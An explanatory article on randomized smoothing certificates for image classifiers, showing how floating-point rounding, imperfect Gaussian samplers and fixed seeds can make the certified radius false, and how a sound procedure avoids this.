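# Numerical soundness of randomized smoothing certificates

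## What a smoothing certificate claims and how it is computed

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Many defences against adversarial examples later failed against stronger attacks, so some researchers turned to certificates, which rule out every possible attack within a stated distance of the original input. Smoothing was the first certification method to work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

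The proof behind a smoothing certificate assumes real numbers and exact Gaussian noise. A computer uses numbers of limited precision and noise from a deterministic generator, so a certificate can be false for reasons that the proof doesn't cover.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier F, called the base classifier, which takes an input x and returns a class. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to x many times, runs F on each noisy copy, and returns the class that F gives most often. The noise ε follows the distribution N(0, σ²I), so each coordinate (for an image, each colour value of each pixel) receives an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. A certificate is a guarantee about the smoothed classifier only, and F may remain as brittle as before.

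Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem that nearly all later work uses. Suppose F returns class A on x + ε with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier returns A at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here R is the certified radius and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. A more general version uses a lower bound p on the probability of the top class and an upper bound p′ on the probability of every other class. Its radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)), which reduces to the simple formula when p′ = 1 − p. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 levels of an ordinary image, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

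The theorem follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing. For a fixed displacement δ, the proof finds the lowest probability with which F could return A under noise centered at x + δ, given only that F returns A with probability p under noise centered at x. The two noise distributions are Gaussians with the same spread, and the ratio of the second density to the first at a point z is exp(δᵀz/σ² + b), where b does not depend on z. The ratio therefore depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. By the lemma, the
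worst possible F returns A exactly where this ratio is lowest, which is a half-space facing away from δ, and some other class everywhere else. Under the shifted noise, that half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

F can be a network of any design, or even a random function, because the argument uses only one number from it, p. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) therefore writes the certificate as a function of p alone. The argument does depend on the noise, because it uses the exact Gaussian density at exactly the point x + ε. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives an example of what happens when the noise distribution is changed. If a system discards nine out of ten noisy inputs before voting, and one label wins 90% of the rest, the event "retained and given this label" has a Gaussian probability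 of only 0.09, and that is the quantity the proof controls. If 0.9 is used in the formula instead, the prediction can change inside the resulting radius.

Another condition, easy to overlook, is that F's answer on one noisy copy must not depend on earlier inputs and outputs. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the obvious counterexample of a classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 from then on, so that certification would finish long before the output changes.

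Cohen and colleagues also showed that their radius is tight. For any displacement longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p whose smoothed version changes class there, so nobody can certify a larger ball from p alone. The formula therefore has no margin for numerical error, and any overestimate of p gives a radius that the theorem does not support. Such a radius may still be correct, because a certificate is false only when the ball contains a point that the smoothed classifier labels differently from the input. For example, the same paper constructs a smoothed classifier that gives the same class everywhere, even though the radius that the theorem certifies at one input can be arbitrarily close to zero.

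Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that even a true certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest change of class and gives no information about whether the class is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can receive a valid certificate for the wrong label.

### From votes to a radius

The theorem requires p, a probability that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a procedure they call CERTIFY. This is still the usual method, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which seeks a method that takes less computation, starts from the same radius formula and sampling.

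CERTIFY first runs F on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most frequent class as its guess at A. It then draws n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and counts how many of them F assigns to the guessed class. From that count it computes a lower bound p on the true probability. If p is above 1/2, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

The second batch has to be fresh because using the same votes to pick the winner and measure its share would bias the winner's count upwards, and the formulas for a binomial count would no longer apply. A wrong guess from the first batch does little harm, because a class with a true share below 1/2 will almost always fail the test on the second batch, and the procedure will then abstain.

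With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for the smoothed classifier. The failure probability α is usually 0.001. It applies to each input separately, so a run over 10,000 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one test per input. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that someone who finds 100,000 samples too few cannot simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up α.

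A deployed system also predicts by vote, because it can only approximate the smoothed classifier. The procedure PREDICT, also from Cohen and colleagues, draws noisy copies of the incoming image and compares the counts of the two leading classes with a binomial test. It returns the winner only if the lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a full certification. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still make the system keep abstaining by moving the image to a point where the vote is nearly even.

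### Two lower bounds and a worked case

Everything now hangs on how CERTIFY gets from a count to p. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. Given k votes for class A out of n, it is the smallest value q for which a binomial count with success probability q would reach k or more with probability above α:

p = inf{ q : P(Binomial(n, q) ≥ k) > α }.

If the true probability were lower than this bound, a count of k or more would occur with probability at most α. The bound holds for every n, however small.

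A looser alternative comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent votes exceeds its true mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting that equal to α and solving gives

p = k/n − √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

In the best possible outcome, all n = 100,000 votes go to one class, which happens with probability qⁿ if each vote goes to that class with probability q. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the q at which qⁿ = α. For α = 0.001 this is α^(1/n) = 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. Hoeffding's bound is 1 − 0.0059 = 0.9941, which gives a radius of 2.52σ. With σ = 0.5, the same votes certify a radius of 1.9 under Clopper–Pearson and 1.26 under Hoeffding. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it subtracts the same amount however the votes split, while the uncertainty about a proportion shrinks as the proportion approaches 1.

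The largest radius that can be certified at these settings is 3.81σ. This limit is why published curves of certified accuracy against radius fall abruptly to zero at their right-hand end. More sampling raises it only slightly, to about 4.35σ for a million unanimous votes. According to Voráček and Hein, 99,900 votes out of 100,000 are enough to certify a radius of 3σ, while 50,500 are enough to establish the class but give no useful radius.

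The steepness of Φ⁻¹ near 1 matters for everything that can go wrong numerically. Differentiating the radius formula shows how an error dp in the bound carries over into the radius:

dR = σ·dp / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the standard normal density. At p = 0.95 the density is 0.103, so dR is about 9.7σ·dp. At p = 0.99993 the density is 0.00028 and dR is about 3,600σ·dp, some 370 times as much. An overestimate of 0.00001 in p adds 0.0001σ to the radius in the first case and roughly 0.04σ in the second. One vote in 100,000 is also 0.00001. If a single noisy copy defects from an otherwise unanimous count, the Clopper–Pearson bound drops to 0.99991 and the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. The certificates with the largest radii for a given σ are therefore the ones that a small numerical error distorts most.

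### Floating-point numbers and rounding

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand (many papers write "mantissa"), which holds the leading binary digits. Its value is ±1.m × 2ᵉ, where m is the stored digits and e is the exponent; the leading 1 is not stored. Under the IEEE 754 standard, half precision uses 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the significand. Single precision uses 1, 8 and 23, and double precision uses 1, 11 and 52.

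The length of the significand determines the gap between neighbouring numbers. Just above 1, the gap is about 0.001 in half precision, 0.0000001 in single and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double, and it doubles at each higher power of two. A result that falls in a gap must be rounded to one of its ends, usually the nearer one, with ties going to the number whose last binary digit is 0. In half precision, the largest number below 1 is about 0.9995, so the 0.99993 from the worked case would round to 1 and give an infinite certified radius, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. Standard code avoids this by computing the bound in double precision, and a sound procedure takes further care over this step.

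To add two numbers, the computer shifts the one with the smaller exponent to match the other, adds them, and rounds the sum. The symbol ⊕ denotes this rounded addition. Voráček and Hein illustrate it with a toy format of 8 bits (1 for the sign, 3 for the exponent, 4 for the significand), in which 6.5 ⊕ 4.5 and 6.5 ⊕ 4.75 both equal 11. The exact second sum, 11.25, lies halfway between two representable numbers. If 6.5 is a pixel value and 4.5 and 4.75 are noise, two different draws have produced the same noisy pixel. The order of additions can also change the result, which is relevant to neural networks because they consist largely of long sums. In the toy format, (2.375 ⊕ 3.75) ⊕ 3.25 is 9, while 2.375 ⊕ (3.75 ⊕ 3.25) is 9.5.

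### Sampling error and numerical error

Two kinds of error can make a certificate false. One is sampling error, which occurs when the 100,000 noisy copies happen to favour class A more than the Gaussian distribution does, enough to push the lower bound above the true probability. The failure probability α covers only this kind of error. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines α as the chance that the confidence interval misses the true value.

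Numerical error is any difference between the calculation in the proof and the calculation on the machine. The noise may not be Gaussian, the noisy image may not equal x + ε, or the computed bound may be slightly too high. The guarantee assumes that each vote comes from the right distribution and that the arithmetic afterwards is correct, so α does not account for these errors. Increasing the number of samples n reduces sampling error, but a bias in the noise or the addition is present in every vote, so a larger n only gives a tighter bound on the wrong probability.

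Rounding errors can make a smoothing certificate false even when they are tiny compared with the certified radius. Voráček and Hein put these errors at around 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻⁴ in half precision, compared with a radius of 0.5. But a theorem that holds for every F doesn't limit how much F can react to a change of 10⁻⁸, and they constructed classifiers that exploit the rounding to obtain false certificates. On the ordinary networks they tested, sound and unsound certificates were nearly the same, but this doesn't prove that the same holds for other networks.

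The table lists the steps of the computation in order, from the noise to the deployed vote. The formats come from a copy of the widely reused smoothing code that Microsoft released under an open licence. This code draws the noise on the graphics processor in the image's format, usually single precision, and uses the Python libraries statsmodels and SciPy for the statistics.

| Step | Usual number format | Assumption of the theorem that the step can break |
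|---|---|---|
| Draw the noise and multiply it by σ | Single precision | The draws are independent and exactly Gaussian |
| Add the noise to the image | Single precision | The noisy image is exactly x + ε, so moving x moves the whole distribution with it |
| Run F on the noisy image | Single or half precision | F is one fixed function (or a random one with independent draws), whatever came before and whatever else is in the batch |
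| Count the votes | Integers | None through rounding, since the counts are exact; the binomial formula still needs independent votes |
| Compute the lower bound p | Double precision | p lies below the true probability, except with probability α |
| Compute the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) | Double precision | The reported radius is no larger than the exact value of the formula |
| Vote again at deployment | As in the first four steps | The deployed classifier and noise are the ones that the certificate describes |

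## How rounding the noisy input makes a certificate false

The second step of the computation, adding the noise to the image, can by itself make a certificate false. Floating-point addition leaves traces of the original pixel value in the last digits of the noisy value. These traces are far too small to see, but the theorem covers every base classifier, including one whose output depends on them.

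### Sums that cannot occur

In the toy 8-bit format from the previous section, neighbouring numbers are 0.25 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.125 apart between 2 and 4. Suppose a pixel has the value 6.5. To produce a noisy value of 2.125, the noise would have to be about −4.375, which the format doesn't contain. The nearest available noise values, −4.5 and −4.25, give exactly 2 and 2.25. So, as Voráček and Hein point out, a pixel of 6.5 can never produce 2.125, even though the format contains that number. A pixel of 0 can produce it, when the noise is 2.125. Anyone who observes 2.125 therefore knows that the original pixel was not 6.5.

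The missing values become more common closer to zero. The format has 16 numbers from 1 up to but not including 2, but sums that start from 6.5 reach only four of them (1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75). Getting from 6.5 to a small result requires large negative noise, and large numbers are coarsely spaced. The results have the same coarse spacing, even though the format has finer numbers in that range.

Even two similar pixel values leave different gaps in the noisy values they can produce. For example, 6.25 ⊕ (−3.875) is 2.375. Getting 2.375 from 6.5 would require noise of −4.125, which the format can't represent because the spacing between its numbers doubles at magnitude 4.

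Researchers first exploited traces of this kind in differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can infer one person's data from them. The first smoothing guarantees used inequalities from that field. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the textbook way to draw noise from the Laplace distribution never produces some double-precision numbers, and that an attacker can use these gaps to break the privacy guarantee within a few queries.

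Better noise doesn't solve the problem. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022), in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, examined three open-source privacy libraries, two of which used an arbitrary-precision package to draw noise without holes. All three still leaked information through the step that adds the noise to the true value. Adding any double-precision number to a fixed x gives a multiple of half the gap between adjacent doubles at x. Adding noise to 1 therefore always gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, while adding it to 0 leaves the noise unchanged, and the result is often not a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. With Laplace noise of scale 1, about a quarter of the outputs revealed whether the true value was 0 or 1.

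The base classifier F in randomized smoothing receives every noisy copy of the input, so F itself can detect the traces that rounding leaves. The equivalent role in differential privacy belongs to an outside attacker who sees the published number.

### A one-line classifier with a false certificate

Voráček and Hein turned this into a base classifier for a single pixel x:

F_a(x) = [(x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x].

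The symbol ⊖ means rounded subtraction, and the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The classifier subtracts a fixed number a from x, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals x.

In the toy format with a = 6.5, subtracting 6.5 from the input 2.25 gives −4.25, which the format contains, so adding 6.5 back restores 2.25. Subtracting 6.5 from the input 2.125 gives −4.375, which rounds to −4.5, so adding 6.5 back gives 2. The classifier returns 1 for 2.25 and 0 for 2.125.

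If x was made by adding noise to a, the check almost always succeeds, which follows from a result John Reiser and Donald Knuth proved in 1975. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, Voráček and Hein (2022) report roughly one exception in 10⁸ random trials. F_a is only an approximate test of whether x could have come from a. An exact test is possible, but they preferred one that can be written in one line.

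The demonstration uses a = 210/255, a fairly bright pixel, and σ = 0.5, with 100,000 noise values drawn in double precision. The share of noisy copies in class 1 was about 1.0 when the true pixel was a and 0.46 when it was 0.

The figure of 0.46 is the probability that the round trip leaves a pure noise value n unchanged. If n lies between a/2 and 2a (about 0.41 to 1.65), as about a fifth of draws do, the subtraction is exact and the check always succeeds. Other draws can lose digits. If n is −0.3, for example, n ⊖ a is about −1.12, where double-precision numbers are four times as far apart as they are near 0.3, so only about one such draw in four is unchanged. Averaging over the whole Gaussian gives about 0.46.

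CERTIFY does not account for this. At a, it counts an almost unanimous vote and certifies class 1 with the radii from the earlier worked case, 1.26 under Hoeffding's bound and 1.9 under Clopper–Pearson. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at pixel value 0, which is 210/255 ≈ 0.82 away, well inside both radii.

Sampling error can't explain the result. With 100,000 copies, the standard error of the share at 0 is about 0.0016, so 0.46 is about 25 standard errors below one half. If the Clopper–Pearson bound at a were valid under exact Gaussian noise, class 1 would still get at least 98% of the vote at a distance of 0.82.

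The failure also occurs without a near-unanimous vote. Voráček and Hein evaluated the same classifier, still with a = 210/255, at the pixel value 200/255. The smoothed classifier again returns class 1, and the certificate covers every pixel value from 0 to 1, including 0, where the class is different.

### From one pixel to CIFAR-10

The example carries over to images directly. A classifier that applies F_a to one chosen pixel and ignores the rest would already produce false certificates. A much more sensitive classifier applies the check to every pixel and returns 1 only if all of them pass:

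G_a(x) = minᵢ [(xᵢ ⊖ aᵢ) ⊕ aᵢ = xᵢ].

Here a is a whole image and i indexes its colour values. Voráček and Hein tested G_a on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values each. With σ = 1, nearly every noisy copy of a passes, and if the vote is unanimous, the certified radius is the maximum, 3.81. An exception rate of one in 10⁸ per colour value would make about three in 100,000 copies fail, which would lower the radius only to about 3.65.

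They then raised 512 randomly chosen colour values in each CIFAR-10 test image by 1/255, the smallest step possible in an ordinary image. Each altered image is √512/255 ≈ 0.089 away from the original. G_a returned 1 on at most 20% of the noisy copies of each altered image.

This can happen even if each colour value rarely fails the check, because a single failure is enough for G_a. If each of the 512 altered values fails independently in only 0.3% of noisy copies, the chance that all of them pass is about 0.2.

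G_a recognizes only one image, so Voráček and Hein combined many such classifiers, one for each image a in a set A. The combined classifier, H_A, returns 1 if any of them returns 1. In effect, H_A is a lookup table that recognizes noisy copies of the images in A and almost nothing else.

With two such tables they built a classifier M that gives correct labels and false certificates at the same time. This is their Proposition 4.1. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and took the first 500 test images of each, so X₀ contains 500 images of class 0 and X₁ contains 500 of class 1. M works as follows:

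1. If the table for X₁ recognizes the noisy image, return class 1.
2. Otherwise, if the table for X₀ recognizes it, return class 0.
3. If neither table does, look at the first colour value alone, and return class 1 if it is above 127/255 and class 0 if not.

With σ = 1, the smoothed version of M labels all 1,000 images correctly, and the standard procedure certifies a radius of 3 for each, with a failure probability of 0.001. Yet each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

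The perturbation is almost the same for every image. It lowers all the colour values except the first by 1/255, so neither table recognizes the image any more. The first colour value then decides the class, and the perturbation moves it by 240/255, upwards for images of class 0 and downwards for images of class 1. This takes it across the threshold from any starting value. The perturbation's total length is about 0.97. Some of the resulting points aren't valid images, because a colour value falls below 0 or rises above 1, but the certificate covers every point in the ball.

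Voráček and Hein checked the proposition by running M on 100 noisy copies of each image. They considered this enough for a demonstration because a run with 100,000 copies would take about a day on a 64-core machine. A unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only 1.5, but this still exceeds 0.97, so the smaller test would also give false certificates. The workshop version made the same claim for all 10,000 test images, based on 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 random images.

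The table compares the share of votes guaranteed to the original class by the theorem with the share it actually gets. The guaranteed shares come from the formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) in the previous section. They assume a unanimous vote at the original input for F_a and G_a and a certified radius of 3 for M. The last figure for M assumes that neither table recognizes the perturbed image, so that only the first colour value matters.

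| Base classifier | σ | Distance moved | Share the theorem guarantees | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_a, one pixel | 0.5 | 0.82 | at least 0.98 | 0.46 |
| G_a, one image | 1 | 0.089 | at least 0.9999 | at most 0.2 |
| M, 1,000 images | 1 | 0.97 | at least 0.98 | at most about 0.33 |

Voráček and Hein worry that a dishonest vendor could get fake certificates from a certification agency by using M near the images of a known or leaked test set and an ordinary network everywhere else.

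### Why the theorem no longer applies

The proof relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around x and x + δ. Exact Gaussians overlap everywhere, so an event that is nearly certain under one can't be nearly impossible under the other if δ is small compared with σ. This lets us use votes taken at x to draw conclusions about nearby points.

When noise is added to two different pixel values and the sums are rounded, the resulting distributions occupy different sets of numbers. The event "this value could have come from a" has probability 1 when the true pixel is a and a lower probability otherwise. The worst case in the proof is a half-space, but the set that makes the certificate false here consists of isolated numbers scattered along the line.

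For a single pixel, the two sets still share most of their members. For a given pixel value a, Voráček and Hein searched the values within 2/255 of a for the value b that was easiest to tell apart from it, meaning that a noisy version of a was least likely to also be a possible noisy version of b. With σ = 1, that probability was below 0.99 for every a of at least 5/255, and lower still for most a.

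A probability of 0.99 sounds harmless, but an image has thousands of colour values with independent noise. Take a CIFAR-10 image in which at least half of the 3,072 values are above 4/255, and replace each of those 1,536 values with its most distinguishable neighbour. The probability that a noisy copy of the first image could also be a noisy copy of the second is at most

0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

There is about a 2% chance that at least one of 100,000 noisy copies of the first image could also have come from the second. Without some knowledge of F, the votes at the first image therefore give almost no information about the second.

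The two images are at most 2√1536/255 ≈ 0.31 apart. Exact Gaussians with σ = 1 centered that far apart share about 88% of their probability, but after the noisy inputs are rounded, the two distributions share less than a millionth.

More dimensions make this worse. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 colour values, and if half of them leak at the same rate, the corresponding figure is below 10⁻³²⁸. The formula for the certified radius does not include the dimension, so the certificate would not show the difference.

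A certificate can become false because the computer rounds the noise before adding it to the input. If a computer could draw an exact real number ε, add it to x exactly, and round only the sum, every x could produce every number in the format within reach of the noise. The rounding would be a fixed function applied before F, and the theorem would hold for the combination because it holds for any base classifier. In practice, ε is already a floating-point number when it is added to x, and the spacing between floating-point numbers depends on their size. Haney and colleagues make the same distinction for privacy. Their method samples directly from a distribution centred at the true value, because sampling noise around 0 and then adding it would reintroduce the leak. The repair for smoothing also samples the noisy pixel directly.

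### Why nearly Gaussian noise is not enough

Subtracting a small correction from p would account for these errors if the noise on the machine were close to a Gaussian in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If that distance were at most t, the vote share of any base classifier would be off by at most t, and an issuer could allow for that in the radius.

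However, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. A computer format contains finitely many numbers (single precision has about 4.3 billion bit patterns), so the set of possible noisy images is also finite. The machine's distribution gives this set probability 1, while a Gaussian gives it probability 0 because each single point has probability 0. This is true for every sampler, no matter how good, so the correction to p would be useless.

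The same thing happens with the number of heads in many coin tosses. This number follows a binomial distribution, which looks more like a Gaussian as the number of tosses grows, but Xia (2016) notes in *A Dichotomy for CLT in Total Variation* that its total variation distance from any Gaussian is always 1. He proves that for sums of n independent, identically distributed terms with a finite third moment, the distance from the matching Gaussian either stays at 1 for every n or shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. It always stays at 1 when the terms take values only on a grid.

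The distribution function for the coin tosses, which gives the probability of a result below a given threshold, does converge. A test that compares distribution functions would therefore detect almost no error in a good Gaussian sampler. But F can assign any set of inputs to class A, including the set of numbers that a rounded sum can reach, so these inputs don't have to lie on one side of a threshold.

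Devroye and Gravel (2015), in *Sampling with arbitrary precision*, instead call a sampler accurate to within ε if each of its outputs can be paired with an exact draw no more than ε away (here ε is a tolerance, not the noise). The error in any function of the output is then at most the amount the function can change over a distance of ε, which they say is usually easy to control. This is a sensible standard for a simulation that averages a smooth quantity, but for a classifier like F_a, which jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring floating-point numbers, the bound is 1 however small ε is.

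A limit on how quickly F can change would fix the argument. Multiplying the bounds for the individual layers of a deep network gives such a limit, but Voráček and Hein put it at roughly 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰ for the networks that people usually smooth. A limit that large doesn't rule out any change in F, even when rounding errors are only 10⁻⁸.

### What the counterexamples depend on

Voráček and Hein built all of these classifiers as counterexamples. They argue that because F_a is so simple, the same effect may occur in standard networks, and they note that H_A needs only linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), which are ordinary parts of a neural network. This is fairly weak evidence about trained networks, because a network may be able to represent a function that training would never produce. Ordinary training does little to make a network detect whether a pixel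 keeps its exact value after a subtraction and an addition. The counterexamples do establish that the theorem alone can't justify a certificate computed with rounded sums. Relying on such a certificate requires a further argument about the particular F, and nobody has one for a typical deep network.

The effect also requires every calculation to use the same precision. Voráček and Hein confirmed it in single and in double precision and expect it in half precision too. Mixing single and double precision probably removes it. For example, rescaling an image's pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 in single precision and then switching to double removes the effect, because the rescaling has already discarded the last digits that F_a compares.

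Standard smoothing code normally meets this condition, because the image, the noise and their sum share one format. Running F in a higher precision than the addition wouldn't remove the leak. F_a as written would stop working, but the noisy image would still contain the gaps, and a classifier that rounded its intermediate results to the lower precision would detect them again.

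## What software Gaussian samplers produce

The false certificates in the previous section come from adding the noise, but the noise itself is also not exactly Gaussian. Software turns bits from a stream into a number between 0 and 1, then turns that number into a Gaussian value, rounding along the way. Voráček and Hein regard the resulting distribution as uncontrolled and argue that a certificate shouldn't depend on it.

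### From bits to a uniform number

The bits come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a starting value (the seed) into a long sequence. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, uses the generator PCG64 by default. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) explains how PCG64 works. It stores a 128-bit number. At each step it multiplies this number by a constant, adds another constant, keeps the last 128 bits, and scrambles them into a 64-bit output. The usual smoothing code runs on PyTorch, which uses a generator called Philox on graphics processors (GPUs). Philox runs a counter through a cipher that its designers weakened for speed.

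To get a uniform number, the software reads b of these bits as an integer and divides by 2ᵇ. *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees* (Saad and Lee, 2025) reports that NumPy and PyTorch use 24 bits in single precision and 53 in double. The division is exact, but its results are evenly spaced, while floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. The 24-bit version can return only 1.57% of the single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, and the smallest positive one is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Samplers turn uniform numbers close to 0 or 1 into the largest noise values, so the coarse spacing matters most in the tails.

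### From a uniform number to a Gaussian one

The Box–Muller method turns two uniform numbers, u₁ and u₂, into two Gaussian values:

r = √(−2 ln u₁), θ = 2πu₂, ε₁ = r cos θ, ε₂ = r sin θ.

In exact real arithmetic, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and exactly Gaussian, but on a computer the logarithm, square root, angle, sine, cosine and final products all have rounding errors.

PyTorch uses Box–Muller on CPUs. Graph Technology Developers' *normal_fill Class*, which reproduces part of PyTorch's source code, shows that the library first fills an array with uniform numbers in the array's own format, so single-precision noise starts from 24-bit uniform numbers. The library then works through the array in blocks of 16. Graph Technology Developers' *normal_fill_16 Class* shows that it pairs each of the first eight numbers in a block with the one eight places later and replaces the pair with two Gaussian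 values. It uses 1 − u₁ in place of u₁ because u₁ can be 0 and the logarithm of 0 is infinite.

The GPU version seems to use the same method. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *How does torch.randn generate variates?*, it uses a Box–Muller routine from cuRAND, NVIDIA's random-number library. AMD's published source code for its own GPUs also uses Box–Muller, but starts from 32-bit integers.

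NumPy uses the Ziggurat method, which divides the area under the Gaussian curve into pieces of equal size. Dahiya and colleagues describe how one 64-bit integer is usually enough for a draw. Eight bits determine the piece, one bit determines the sign, and the rest determine a position inside the piece. Most draws need only a table lookup and a multiplication, so the rounding is in the table's entries and the product. Some positions may fall outside the curve, so the algorithm must compare them with a computed density, which is also rounded. A separate routine handles the tail.

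The simplest method in theory is inversion, which applies Φ⁻¹ (the function from the radius formula) to a single uniform number. JAX, Google's numerical library, has used a version based on the inverse error function. Software can only approximate Φ⁻¹, and the function is so steep near 0 and 1 that neighbouring uniform numbers give widely separated noise values.

### The missing tail

In Box–Muller, neither Gaussian value can exceed r, and r is largest when u₁ is smallest. With b-bit uniform numbers the smallest usable value is 2⁻ᵇ, so no noise value can exceed

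√(−2 ln 2⁻ᵇ) = √(2b ln 2)

in units of σ. This is 5.77 for 24 bits and 6.66 for 32. Saad and Lee confirmed the second figure indirectly. They ran every possible 32-bit input through a sampler in the GNU Scientific Library that uses the formula for r, and its largest output was 6.66.

An exact Gaussian has no limit on the size of its values. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about 15.05 billion noise values (150,528 per copy). The table shows how many of these values would be expected to fall beyond each limit, counting both tails, if the noise were exactly Gaussian.

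| Method and uniform bits | Largest noise value | Expected draws beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, 24 bits | 5.29σ | about 1,800 |
| Box–Muller, 24 bits | 5.77σ | about 121 |
| Box–Muller, 32 bits | 6.66σ | about 0.41 |
| Box–Muller, 53 bits | 8.57σ | about 0.00000015 |

For a CIFAR-10 image, which is much smaller, the figure for 24-bit Box–Muller is only about 2.5.

Even 121 missing values can affect a certificate. An exact Gaussian would put at least one coordinate beyond 5.77σ in about 0.12% of the noisy ImageNet copies, but the sampler never produces a value that large. If this were the sampler's only fault, the vote share of any base classifier could be off by up to 0.0012. Subtracting that from the lower bound p would cut the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.02σ. At p = 0.95, the same correction would reduce the radius by only 0.012σ. With 32-bit uniform numbers, the correction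 would reduce even the largest radius by only about 0.015σ.

This correction covers only the missing tail. It doesn't make the certificate sound, because the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and a Gaussian is still 1.

### Gaps between the values

Software samplers also leave gaps between the values they can produce, and Mironov exploited such gaps in Laplace noise. The textbook Laplace sampler uses a form of inversion. It draws a uniform number u, takes its logarithm, and attaches a random sign. If u is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ and the noise has scale 1, neighbouring values of u give results about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² apart near a noise value of 10. Double-precision numbers near 10 are only 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so the sampler can produce roughly one in 1,400 of them.

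An attacker who sees a published statistic can test each possible true value and rule it out if no noise value the sampler can produce would turn it into the published number. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues later extended this kind of attack to Gaussian noise in *Are we there yet?* (2021).

Voráček and Hein don't give a comparable attack on smoothing that exploits a Gaussian sampler, and they expect one to be harder than exploiting the addition. They still replaced the sampler in their sound procedure because keeping it would have left a possible loophole.

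Box–Muller's output has a pattern that an exploit could look for. With 24-bit uniform numbers, the largest value of r is 5.77 and the next largest is 5.65. Apart from rounding, the point (ε₁, ε₂) can lie on a circle with either radius but never between them. A base classifier that stored the original image could subtract it from a noisy copy and check whether the pairs of noise values lie on permitted circles. Shifting the image would move some pairs into the gaps between circles. The attack would need to tolerate the rounding from adding the noise to the image, which blurs the closely spaced circles at small r.

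### Why the bits must be random

The failure probability α is taken over random draws. A program that always starts from the same seed produces the same votes for a given input, so its certificate for that input is either always true or always false.

Someone who knows the seed can exploit this without relying on rounding errors. They can compute the 100,000 noisy copies in advance and build a base classifier that returns class A on those copies and class B everywhere else. The vote for A is then unanimous, although its share under fresh noise would be practically zero. Reproducing the noise isn't difficult, since Modular, a company that makes AI software, documents a function that matches PyTorch's GPU noise bit for bit for arrays of up to about 1.2 million values.

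Voráček and Hein therefore assume only that their sound procedure has access to independent tosses of a fair coin. From n tosses, it gets a uniform integer from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. A pseudorandom generator can't strictly satisfy this assumption, so they suggest a cryptographically secure generator as a reasonable substitute. No test that runs in feasible time can distinguish its output from true coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing.

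This is enough for certification because CERTIFY can serve as such a test. Suppose false certificates for some F and x were noticeably more common with the generator's bits than with real coin tosses. Running CERTIFY and checking whether the radius was too large would then help tell the two sources apart, which a secure generator rules out. The true failure probability can therefore exceed α only by a negligible amount. The argument requires that F runs in feasible time and doesn't depend on the seed, which must be random and secret. It also assumes that nobody can break the generator, which is standard in cryptography but unproven.

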